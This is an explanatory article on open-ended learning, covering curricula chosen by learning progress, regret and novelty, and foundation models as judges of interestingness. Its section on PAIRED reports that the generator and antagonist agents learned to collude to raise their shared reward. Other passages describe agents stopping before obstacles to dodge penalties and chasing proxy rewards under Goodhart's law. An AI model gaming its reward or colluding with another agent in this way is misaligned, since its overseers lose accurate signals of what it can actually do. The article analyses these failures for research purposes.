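# Open-ended learning guided by models of what humans find interesting

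## What open-ended learning is

Open-ended learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to build systems which keep finding new things to learn, with no final goal. An open-ended system picks its own problems and builds on the result of each, while a conventional learning system works on a problem its designers picked, such as winning at Go. The idea has roots in artificial life, the study of simulated evolution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) presented it in *Open-endedness* as a grand challenge for computer science that few people had heard of.

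A rich world offers endless things to learn, most of them not worth learning, so the hard part is choosing among them. Since 2023, some researchers have handed part of this choice to foundation models, which are large models trained on a broad range of human-made data. The best-known kind, the language model, learns by predicting the next word across huge collections of text. People write about what excites and bores them, so a model trained on their writing may also have learned roughly what interests them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) relies on this possibility, using a language model as a "model of interestingness" to judge which tasks are new and worthwhile by human standards.

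Much of this work relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in a simulated or real environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than early ones. Zhang and colleagues' environments include Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The agent sees a nine-by-nine grid of land, receives a task such as collecting wood, and earns a reward of 1 on completing it. A task therefore consists of a request and a test of success. Because the task is part of the agent's input, a single policy can learn many tasks. A person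 or program must choose which tasks the agent practises, in what order and how often, a schedule called a curriculum.

### Stepping stones

In a search for a fixed goal, the designer writes a score that measures closeness to the goal, and the program keeps whatever raises the score. Evolutionary algorithms work this way, copying, varying and selecting candidate solutions over many generations according to a score called fitness. Biological evolution has no such goal. Organisms survive and reproduce or they don't, and nobody set flight or the human brain as a goal at the start. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the point to technology, mathematics and art, which as wholes have no single fixed goal, although the people working in them have many. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) take science as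 their model, in which people form hypotheses from what they know, try to refute them by experiment, and add the results to the knowledge they use to form the next hypotheses.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, draw on a view in biology, which they call controversial, that natural selection is not the main reason living things grew complex and may even have held complexity back. Their argument for engineers depends only on the weaker claim that evolution got as far as it did with no final target.

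A stepping stone is an earlier task or solution that makes a later one reachable, often in a way nobody foresaw. A score that measures closeness to the goal may not reward stepping stones at all. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart seems like the direct way to get free, but it doesn't work. The wearer has to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when the score misdirects the search in this way. Designers can sometimes avoid this by setting a series of graded, easier goals, but they must know the stepping stones beforehand, and they are less likely to know them when the goal is more ambitious.

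Stanley and Lehman extended the argument beyond algorithms in a popular 2015 book. FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a set of reading notes on the book, collects many of its examples. Early computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed without computing in mind. The Wright brothers needed an engine, and its inventors had not been thinking of aircraft. In 1946 Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron, a radar component, had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket, which led to the use of microwaves in kitchens. Such stories are easy to collect and prove little by themselves. The Wright brothers, for example, were trying to fly. Stanley and Lehman allow for this, since they think a goal one stepping stone away is worth aiming at and object to goals that are many steps away. However, it is much easier to judge in hindsight whether a goal was one step away than to judge it at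 the time.

A better test comes from Picbreeder, a website on which visitors breed pictures. Visitors pick the images they find appealing from a batch, and the program produces variations on them. Other visitors can continue from any published result. One line of visitors arrived at a convincing skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and visitors chose them for their own appeal, without aiming for a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used the same algorithm and image encoding but made the skull the goal, selecting at each generation for resemblance to it. They gave the program ten times the population and up to 30,000 generations, but none of 20 runs produced the skull. Only one run out of 20 reproduced a picture of an eye, at generation 4,840, though a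 visitor had found it in 12 generations. The program reproduced only the two simplest targets in more than half the runs, and the networks that encoded them were two to four times larger than the originals.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made things worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and the search would have discarded them sooner. This seems right, but the comparison both added a goal and removed the human visitors and their taste. It therefore can't show how much of Picbreeder's success came from having no target and how much from having people do the selecting. A rerun of the site would also be unlikely to produce the skull again. Woolley and Stanley grant that the algorithm found it only once, but reply that such a system should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting pictures of some kind.

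Without people to guide it, undirected search is weak because most of what it could find has no value. Stanley and Lehman concede in their book that nearly all possible images look like television static. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, point out that in a large space of behaviours a search for novelty can use most of its resources in regions that never lead anywhere. Lehman and Stanley found the same problem with simulated robots in a maze full of deceptive dead ends. Novelty search, which rewarded a robot for ending up where no earlier robot had, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit solved it in 3. Then they opened the outer walls, so that a robot could do something new by wandering off into empty space in a slightly different direction. Novelty search now succeeded in only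 5 of 100 runs. Selection for closeness did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100, so the result doesn't favour fixed goals either. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, Picbreeder's visitors rewarded what was interesting, whereas novelty search used novelty as a proxy for it.

### A definition: novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness as producing things that are new and that also make sense to someone who has been following what came before. The second condition is needed because novelty alone would include empty space and static.

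Their definition involves a system, which produces a sequence of outputs or "artifacts", and an observer, who watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes next. The artifacts might be scientific papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if both of these conditions hold:

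- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A sequence of artifacts is novel if, for an observer whose knowledge is fixed at any moment, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The sequence is learnable if the observer predicts any given artifact with less error after seeing more of the history before it.

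Television static fails on novelty. An observer's predictions improve while it learns the statistics of the random dots, but once its model matches those statistics, later frames are no harder to predict. Each frame still differs from the last, but this remaining randomness is the same for every frame and averages out in E. If someone instead keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each with its own unrelated pattern of noise, the observer keeps being surprised, so novelty may hold. Learnability fails, however, because having seen the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues use these two cases to show that neither condition is enough on its own.

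A repeating pattern fails in a simpler way. Suppose a light repeatedly flashes red, green, blue. An observer who has spotted the rule predicts every later flash without error, so no later flash is harder to predict than the ones before. Learnability, read literally, also fails, because an error of zero cannot shrink.

A stream of new mathematical results can pass this test. The closest example in Hughes and colleagues is a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. A student who knows Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, yet reading each makes the next less strange. Similarly, someone who knows school algebra could not guess the theorems of calculus, and would be even further from guessing those that build on calculus, but learning what a derivative is makes the chain rule easier to follow. The results must keep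 building on earlier ones, though. A program that printed 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 3 = 5, and so on for ever would fail for the same reason as the flashing light, even though each statement would be true and new.

No real body of mathematics strictly meets the learnability condition, because a single paper on an unrelated topic that helps with nothing later violates it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is rather strict and suggest requiring only that a longer history be very likely to help. A stream can also meet the condition and still be of little use. They warn that an open-ended system working on all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems.

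### Why the observer matters

Both conditions describe an observer's errors, so the same sequence can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design unpredictable and learns nothing. An aerospace engineering student finds the designs surprising and learns from them. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject finds none of them surprising.

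The Go program AlphaGo is a less fanciful example. Training produced a series of policies whose moves surprised professional players, who then improved by studying them. None of those policies would be novel to a being who already knew perfect play. For an average club player, the program's style eventually becomes so strange that studying it no longer helps, and the series stops being open-ended for that player. Forgetting can have the same effect. A person who reads ever harder encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and then having read more articles no longer makes the next one easier. Hughes and colleagues base part of their safety argument on these human limits, since people can't oversee what they can no longer follow.

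The observer also decides what is interesting by choosing ℓ, that is, which features of an artifact to try to predict. The research student, for example, considers a paper's method and ignores its typeface. To stop observers from cheating, Hughes and colleagues require them to choose ℓ before they know anything about the system.

Although the definition depends on an observer, Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed. An experimenter can show people the sequence and record how well they predict it. They also acknowledge that Stepney and Hickinbotham doubt whether anyone can quantify open-endedness. An earlier definition by Sigaud and others also included an observer, but required only that something new to that observer always turn up later. Hughes and colleagues add learnability partly because white noise could otherwise count as open-ended.

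By this standard, a foundation model alone is not open-ended. It has learned from a fixed body of data, so an observer able to model that data would eventually stop being surprised by its output. Hughes and colleagues accept that retraining on fresh data complicates this point. They propose building a "proxy observer" into a system to stand in for human observers and steer the system towards output they will find novel and learnable. They see foundation models as good candidates for this role.

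### The loop and its bottleneck

A system with such a stand-in runs through roughly the following loop.

1. Propose a task, either by drawing one from a fixed list or by writing a new one.
2. Check that the agent can learn it at its present level, commonly by its learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on the task.
3. Judge whether the task is interesting: worth learning, and different enough from what the agent can already do.
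4. Train the agent on it.
5. Test the result with a success detector, which is code or a model that decides whether the agent has completed the task.
6. Store the task or the solution in an archive, from which the system builds later proposals.

The archive stores stepping stones. Since nobody can tell in advance which entries will matter, it makes sense to keep more of them than currently look useful.

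Under the definition, a sequence is learnable for an observer if its history helps the observer predict what comes next, but in this loop a task is learnable for an agent if practice raises the agent's success rate. An agent can keep mastering such tasks long after a person watching has stopped seeing anything new.

The choice of task therefore becomes the bottleneck. In a rich environment, most randomly drawn tasks are impossible or far too hard for the agent's current ability. A check on learning progress can screen those out, but infinitely many tasks remain. Zhang and colleagues imagine a household robot that learns to lay out the silverware, then endlessly learns slightly different layouts. In Crafter, an agent could similarly learn to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four. Each of these tasks is achievable and technically new. Training faster wouldn't help, because the agent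 would only get through the silverware arrangements sooner, and practice on collecting a tenth piece of wood would still take time away from practice on a tool that opens up the rest of the game.

Choosing tasks well matters most when the supply of tasks is practically unlimited, which is the condition open-ended learning aims for. Not every system has reached it. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated three-dimensional world with some 25 billion possible task variants, showed little that was new after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network. Better task choices can't help a system once its world offers nothing new to learn.

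Writing the curriculum by hand is infeasible at that scale, because the writer would have to know how hard every task is for an agent whose skills keep changing. A rule for what counts as "interesting" has proved about as hard to write. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to Justice Potter Stewart's remark "I know it when I see it", since people readily judge what is interesting but cannot say how they do it.

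## Choosing tasks the agent can learn

An agent learns most from tasks at which it sometimes succeeds and could succeed more often. If every attempt fails, the agent earns no reward, so training gets no signal about which actions helped. Practice also does little for a task the agent already completes every time. The most useful tasks therefore change as the agent learns.

Researchers have mainly used four rules to find tasks the agent can learn. The simplest is to pick tasks at random. The second keeps tasks on which the agent's score falls within fixed limits. The third favours tasks with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. The fourth, which OMNI uses, favours tasks with high learning progress.

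### Random choice

Uniform sampling gives every task the same chance of selection. It needs no tests or settings, and because old tasks keep coming up, the agent is less likely to forget them. However, it can be very slow. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a chain of N tasks, each learnable only after the one before it. The agent can learn only one task at a time, so only one attempt in N is useful. Uniform sampling then needs at least N times as many attempts as a perfect curriculum.

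Researchers at OpenAI tested this in Minecraft by asking an agent to obtain one of 107 items within five minutes. They counted an item as learned once the agent succeeded at least 5% of the time. With uniform sampling, the agent learned 17 items, all found on the surface, such as dirt and saplings, and then stopped improving.

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent trained with uniform sampling learned only 4 of 1,128 tasks, this time counting a task as learned at 20% success. The experiment's design largely guaranteed a poor result. The researchers had added 1,023 tasks that they assumed the agent would always fail, and uniform sampling picked these about 91% of the time. Most tasks in a rich world are beyond an agent's abilities, but the researchers chose the exact proportion here.

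### Fixed limits on difficulty

A designer can avoid hopeless tasks by keeping only those where the agent's score falls within set limits. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, using a simulated two-legged walker and a growing set of obstacle courses. POET starts with flat ground and makes new courses by randomly changing old ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that keeps training on that course.

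The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. Once a course's agent scores 200, POET may use that course as a parent. It generates 512 candidate courses at a time and admits only those on which the agent already scores between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are too hard for now or too easy. POET also tries agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's agent if another does better there.

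Wang and colleagues tested whether this gradual route mattered by training new agents from scratch, with the same optimiser, on three hard courses that POET had invented and solved. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new agents learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Agents trained on a separate curriculum that gradually built up towards POET's hardest courses also failed to solve them. The comparison favours POET somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose courses that POET had already solved. It also tests the whole system, including the exchange of agents between courses, so it can't show that 50 and 300 were good limits.

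Someone has to choose those limits, and they make sense only for this walker and this scoring method. Applying them also takes a lot of computation, because POET must generate and test many courses that it then discards. Each run used 256 processor cores.

Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that an agent's success rate can stay low even after it has learned a task perfectly, a problem that better limits wouldn't solve. In Minecraft, for example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate can't exceed 20%. A rule that selects tasks with success rates between, say, 10% and 90% would keep assigning jungle planks for ever.

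### Regret

Regret adapts to the agent without fixed limits. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED, in which one program, the generator, builds mazes for an agent called the protagonist. If the generator earned its reward by making the protagonist fail, it could simply wall off the goal, and generators trained in this way did build unsolvable mazes. PAIRED therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. Nobody knows the best achievable score, so the antagonist's score stands in for it:

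regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The generator and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. The number is zero for an unsolvable maze, where both agents score 0, and for a maze that both solve equally well. The generator therefore gains only from mazes that the antagonist solves better than the protagonist does. If agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores higher on easier mazes, so the generator gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still can't solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the generator has to build a harder one.

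Dennis and colleagues then tested PAIRED's protagonists on unfamiliar mazes designed by people. On one labyrinth, the protagonists succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents whose maze generator was trained only to make them fail and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. On another maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These figures are rough, since each comes from five training runs with ten attempts per run.

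In theory, the protagonist's policy is also guaranteed to have the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a point where neither the protagonist nor the team of generator and antagonist can gain by changing its behaviour. But Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that programs learning against each other may never reach such a point.

PAIRED has to train three networks, and two agents have to attempt every maze. The generator and the antagonist also share a reward, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes how they learned to collude. The generator should set a fair test for both agents, but it gets more reward by helping the antagonist. The gap between the agents' scores may then be a poor guide to what the protagonist could usefully learn.

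Chance can inflate estimated regret even without collusion. Kanitscheider and colleagues object that the best known score on a task may come from a lucky attempt. Suppose a task gives a score of 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin, whatever the agent does. The agent has nothing to learn, so the true regret is zero. PAIRED estimates regret by taking the antagonist's best score over several attempts and subtracting the protagonist's average. With five attempts, the antagonist's best score will be 1 about 97% of the time, while the protagonist will average 0.5. The estimated regret therefore averages about 0.47, which makes the coin toss appear worth practising.

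Later methods still use regret but search for it differently. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) presents MAESTRO, a method for two-player games, where the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of levels on which the learning agent has had high regret. It then trains the agent on high-regret pairs of level and opponent. Pairs matter because, as Samvelyan's regret estimates for laser tag and car racing show, the level and the opponent that each have the highest average regret need not form the pair with the highest regret. These stores could still fill up with levels on which regret was high only by chance.

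### How learning progress works

Choosing tasks by learning progress avoids both the jungle planks and the coin toss, because learning progress measures changes in the success rate. Once the agent has learned to collect jungle planks whenever it can, its success rate stays near 20%, and its learning progress falls to about zero. The success rate on a coin toss doesn't change at all, apart from noise.

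That noise makes progress hard to measure. If an agent's true success rate is 5%, a test of 200 attempts will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. Two tests taken close together may therefore show a fall while the agent is improving. Tests taken far apart suffer less from noise but miss recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out this trade-off for the simplest estimate, the difference between two tests divided by the time Δt between them. Its expected squared error is approximately

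2σ² / (nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

where n is the number of attempts in each test, σ² is the variance of a single attempt, and μ″ measures how sharply the success curve bends. A longer gap shrinks the first term and increases the second, and the best compromise is Δt = (8σ² / n(μ″)²)^¼. In practice they replace the two tests with two running averages, which use all the earlier results.

Zhang and colleagues adopt this method with one addition. They first measure how often a policy that acts at random succeeds at each task, and call this rate t_rdn. During training they regularly test the agent on every task and rescale its success rate, t_eval:

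t_norm = (t_eval − t_rdn) / (1 − t_rdn)

An agent no better than random now scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. After each test they update a fast average and a slow one:

p_recent = 0.1 × t_norm + 0.9 × (previous p_recent)

p_gradual = 0.1 × p_recent + 0.9 × (previous p_gradual)

The slow average uses the same formula but takes the fast average as its input, so it lags. Suppose random actions never succeed at a task, and the agent's success rate jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there. After ten tests, the fast average is about 4.0% and the slow one about 2.9%. The gap between them is widest at this point and closes as both approach 5%.

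Before comparing the averages, Zhang and colleagues pass each through a reweighting function, which they take from Kanitscheider and colleagues:

f(p) = (1 − p_θ)p / (p + p_θ(1 − 2p)), with p_θ = 0.1

Learning progress is the absolute difference between the results:

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

The function leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 but moves 0.1 up to 0.5, so the first ten percentage points of success take up half the scale. Its effect is clearest for two tasks whose averages are both three points apart:

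| Task | p_gradual | p_recent | f(p_gradual) | f(p_recent) | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely started | 2% | 5% | 0.155 | 0.321 | 0.166 |
| Nearly mastered | 90% | 93% | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.004 |

The first task's learning progress is about 43 times that of the second. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many tasks, so they cared more about it starting to succeed at a new task than about making a familiar one more reliable. Hard tasks also need more attempts, because the agent rarely has a success to learn from. The averages also react late, and giving more weight to low success rates partly makes up for the delay. A task stuck at 2% still has zero learning progress, so the rule doesn't favour tasks merely for being hard.

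The first task won't get 43 times as much practice, however. To set each task's share of practice, the system standardises learning progress across all tasks, passes the values through an S-shaped curve and scales the results to add up to 1. How much more practice the first task gets therefore depends on the other tasks' learning progress. The curve flattens at the top, which keeps one or two tasks from taking all the practice. Kanitscheider and colleagues aimed to give about 90% of the practice to roughly a fifth of the tasks.

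Without the correction for random success, the reweighting would give too little weight to progress on tasks that are easy to complete by accident. Suppose random actions succeed 40% of the time and the agent has just improved from 40% to 46%. With the raw rates, f rises by only 0.027. The correction converts the same improvement to a rise from 0 to 10%, which increases f by 0.5. In ten shorter training runs per method in Crafter, Zhang and colleagues found that the correction improved both the average success rate and the number of tasks learned.

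The absolute value matters because the agent also needs practice on tasks where its success rate is falling. Kanitscheider and colleagues tried a version that counted only improvements. When their Minecraft agent got better at finding saplings, this version sent it to the surface more often. The agent then improved at obtaining other surface items, which led to still more practice there, while it forgot how to obtain items from underground. The number of items it could obtain dropped sharply, recovered and dropped again. It peaked at 79 items, compared with 82 for the version that also counted declines.

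### What learning progress gains and costs

Only part of the rise from 17 items under uniform sampling to 82 came from the curriculum, because Kanitscheider and colleagues also added an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for obtaining new items whatever its current task. With uniform sampling, a fixed bonus raised the count from 17 to 43. Limiting the bonus to items that the agent couldn't yet obtain reliably raised it to about 70. Choosing tasks by learning progress then added the last 12 or so. They ran each version only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, though they report little variation between runs.

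Zhang and colleagues compared the methods more cleanly, with no exploration bonus and ten runs per method. In Crafter, the agent learned 55 tasks when they were chosen by learning progress and 4 when they were sampled uniformly. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 written instructions, it learned 4 with learning progress and 1 with uniform sampling. The gap in Crafter is partly due to the 1,023 impossible tasks, since choosing tasks by learning progress is a good way to avoid them.

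Learning progress can't make up for a poor supply of tasks, though. In a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, Zhang and colleagues kept adding randomly generated tasks, most of them too hard. The agent learned 2 tasks with learning progress and none with uniform sampling, but the ranges for the two methods overlapped.

Testing takes the most effort. With 25,000 tasks, testing each one once after every 1,000 practice attempts would take 25 tests per practice attempt. A system can avoid this by using only the results of practice, but then it has no information about tasks the agent hasn't practised lately, even if practice on similar tasks has made them easier. Designers can also sort tasks into groups and measure progress for each group, if they already know which tasks belong together.

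### Predicting progress from the text of a task

A language model can estimate progress without testing every task or relying on hand-made groups. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to predict the agent's chance of success from a task and its starting scene. After practice, it updates the model on recent successes and failures and keeps older copies. Its estimate of learning progress is the absolute difference between the current model's prediction and an older copy's. The model learns to represent similar tasks in similar ways, so a success at one task also changes its predictions for related tasks the agent hasn't tried.

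MAGELLAN was tested in Little-Zoo, a text world in which the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of 25,000 tasks, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed to grow plants. Only 25 tasks involved growing a carnivore. In eight runs of 500,000 practice attempts each, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of tasks to reach 90% success in every category. A method with such groups learned faster, but its designers had already put all the impossible tasks into one group, which nobody could do in a world they didn't fully understand.

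MAGELLAN's predicted success rates for tasks kept out of training were off by 0.11 on average. A method that tracked each task separately was off by 0.53, because it predicted zero success on any new task. For growing carnivores, the hardest category, MAGELLAN's error rose to 0.30. Little-Zoo has no chance events, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles noise. Gaven and colleagues used a model with only 248 million parameters and advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

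MAGELLAN still chooses from tasks that someone has supplied. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both writes the tasks and solves them. The environment turns each proposal into a valid problem with a known answer, so the training needs no problems written by people. The model earns one reward for solving a problem and another, the learnability reward, based on how much it can expect to improve by training on the task it proposed. PAIRED also rewards a learner for setting problems of the right difficulty, but in *Absolute Zero* the same model sets and solves them, and there is no antagonist for comparison.

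Nobody can observe future improvement when a task is proposed. Kanitscheider and colleagues use past improvement instead, but a newly written task has none. MAGELLAN addresses this by predicting progress from similar tasks. Another option is to have the model attempt the new task several times and reward the proposer if the model succeeds only sometimes. This takes little compute, but it brings back the problem with the jungle planks, because a middling success rate may be due to chance or lucky guesses. Tasks with fixed, checkable answers reduce this risk but don't remove it.

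Even a perfect measure of learnability would not exclude trivial variants of tasks, such as collecting one more piece of wood. Zhang and colleagues included 90 such variants in Crafter, alongside 15 tasks they considered interesting. Using learning progress to select tasks, the agent learned 55 tasks, but only about 9 of them were among the 15 interesting ones. Learning progress worked as intended, since the agent was getting better at the variants.

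## Scoring novelty with a formula

Learning progress can be as high for collecting a tenth piece of wood as for learning a useful new skill, so a system also needs a measure of what is worth exploring. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to write this measure as a formula. Some formulas score how much a result differs from earlier results. Others score how badly the agent predicted what it saw, or how much its predictions have improved.

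### Distance from earlier behaviour

Novelty search is the method that solved Lehman and Stanley's closed maze in 39 of 40 runs. It needs a description of each candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. In the maze, the description was the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

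ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ are the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, and the candidates with the highest novelty produce the next generation.

Lehman and Stanley use novelty as a stand-in for stepping stones. They give the example of a two-legged robot that can't yet walk. At first it scores well by falling over in a new way. Once the archive holds most ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright to do anything new, and eventually it has to walk.

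They also checked that novelty search wasn't just random search. When they gave every robot a random score, the same algorithm solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs, about as often as selection for closeness to the exit. On an easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for selection for closeness.

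The score depends heavily on the chosen distance. Suppose a designer applies novelty search to Crafter and describes each attempt by how many pieces of wood and how many pickaxes the agent holds at the end. The distance between two attempts is the difference in wood plus the difference in pickaxes. The archive holds three attempts, which ended with one, two and three pieces of wood and no pickaxe. With k = 3, new attempts would score as follows:

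| New attempt | Distances to the archive | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wood, no pickaxe | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 3 wood, 1 pickaxe | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 10 wood, no pickaxe | 9, 8, 7 | 8 |

The first pickaxe makes much of the game reachable, but it scores no higher than a fourth piece of wood, and ten pieces of wood score four times as much. The designer could count each pickaxe as five items, which would raise the score for the first pickaxe to 6. But once that attempt is in the archive, a second, useless pickaxe scores about 8.7. The designer could instead record only whether the agent has any wood and any pickaxe. That removes the reward for repetition, but also the reward for gathering enough wood to make a tool. The designer can only choose well by already knowing which differences matter, which the score was supposed to help find out.

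Zhang and colleagues see such failures as cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number of items an agent holds may be a fair sign of varied behaviour, but once training rewards that number, the agent has a reason to collect wood endlessly. They argue that hand-written measures of interest consistently fail in this way, but the experiments on individual measures support only part of this sweeping claim.

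In the closed maze, novelty search still worked after large changes to the description of a robot's behaviour. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during an attempt, which gave a description of 400 numbers and vastly more ways for robots to differ, but performance didn't drop significantly. They suggest that this is because their algorithm starts with small neural networks and gradually enlarges them, so simple behaviours appear before erratic ones. They also made the description much coarser by dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, the search still solved the maze, but it took about three times as many evaluations.

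Another simplification, which described a robot only by its distance from the exit, hurt performance much more. Novelty search then solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different parts of the maze can be equally far from the exit, so the search treated them as the same and could miss a stepping stone. Lehman and Stanley conclude that treating different behaviours as the same is harmful when it hides stepping stones. This explains the result, but it is hard to apply when nobody knows which behaviours are stepping stones.

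### Keeping the best of each kind

A search can also limit trivial variety by sorting solutions into a finite number of kinds. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm called MAP-Elites that does this. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few other dimensions, such as its height and weight. These dimensions form a grid, and the algorithm looks for the best solution in each cell:

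1. Generate some random solutions and place each in its cell, keeping only the best one per cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a randomly changed copy of its solution.
3. Measure the copy's performance and find its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the solution already there.
5. Return to step 2.

A slightly heavier robot is now kept only if it reaches an empty cell or is faster than the robot already in its cell. Slow, heavy robots also survive, because they don't have to compete with fast, light ones.

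Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid's dimensions were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling, a version of novelty search and an evolutionary algorithm. It also found better networks than all three, including the evolutionary algorithm, which selected only for performance. The ancestors of good networks often came from distant parts of the grid, so networks in other cells seem to have served as stepping stones. Mouret and Clune called these results preliminary and planned to repeat the experiments.

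The user's choice of dimensions limits what the method can find. In earlier work on soft robots, evolved robots rarely contained a stiff material resembling bone. Mouret and Clune proposed making the amount of bone a dimension, so that the search would look for the best robot for each amount of bone. This works when researchers know what is missing. But suppose the grid records only height and weight, and a hopping robot and a crawling robot have the same height and weight. The algorithm keeps only the faster one, even if the slower one would have led to something better.

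Adding more dimensions quickly increases the computation needed. With ten divisions per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and ten give 10 billion. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) notes that MAP-Elites already needs many evaluations, and describes a version that replaces the grid with regions around a set of points, which lets the user fix the number of cells. Someone still has to choose the dimensions. Once every cell that can be filled is full, the search can improve its solutions but can't add new kinds.

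### Curiosity and the noisy television

Novelty search and MAP-Elites compare whole attempts. A curiosity reward instead applies at each step within an attempt and needs no hand-made description of behaviour. The agent trains a world model, a network that predicts what it will observe after an action. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the simplest version to a 1991 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which uses the size of the prediction error as the reward:

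reward = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

The agent gets more reward where its model predicts badly, so it goes there and collects data. As the model improves, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

This works surprisingly well in video games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. The agents still outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The patterns of bricks get more complicated as the game goes on, and losing brings back the familiar starting wall, so the agent earned more reward by staying in the game.

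Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games the curious agents scored below it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often aligns with the game's score because designers are good at arranging levels to guide players onwards. If so, the formula relied on the designers' decisions about what was interesting, and it would not have that help in a world that nobody designed for players.

The best-known failure of prediction error is the noisy television. Suppose each pixel of a screen is randomly 0 or 1. The model's best guess is 0.5, so its error is 0.5 on every frame, however long it trains. A door that always opens when pushed may start with the same error, but the error soon falls to zero. An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore leave the door and watch the screen. Static isn't novel by Hughes and colleagues' definition, but the curiosity reward depends only on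 the size of the error, not on whether it changes.

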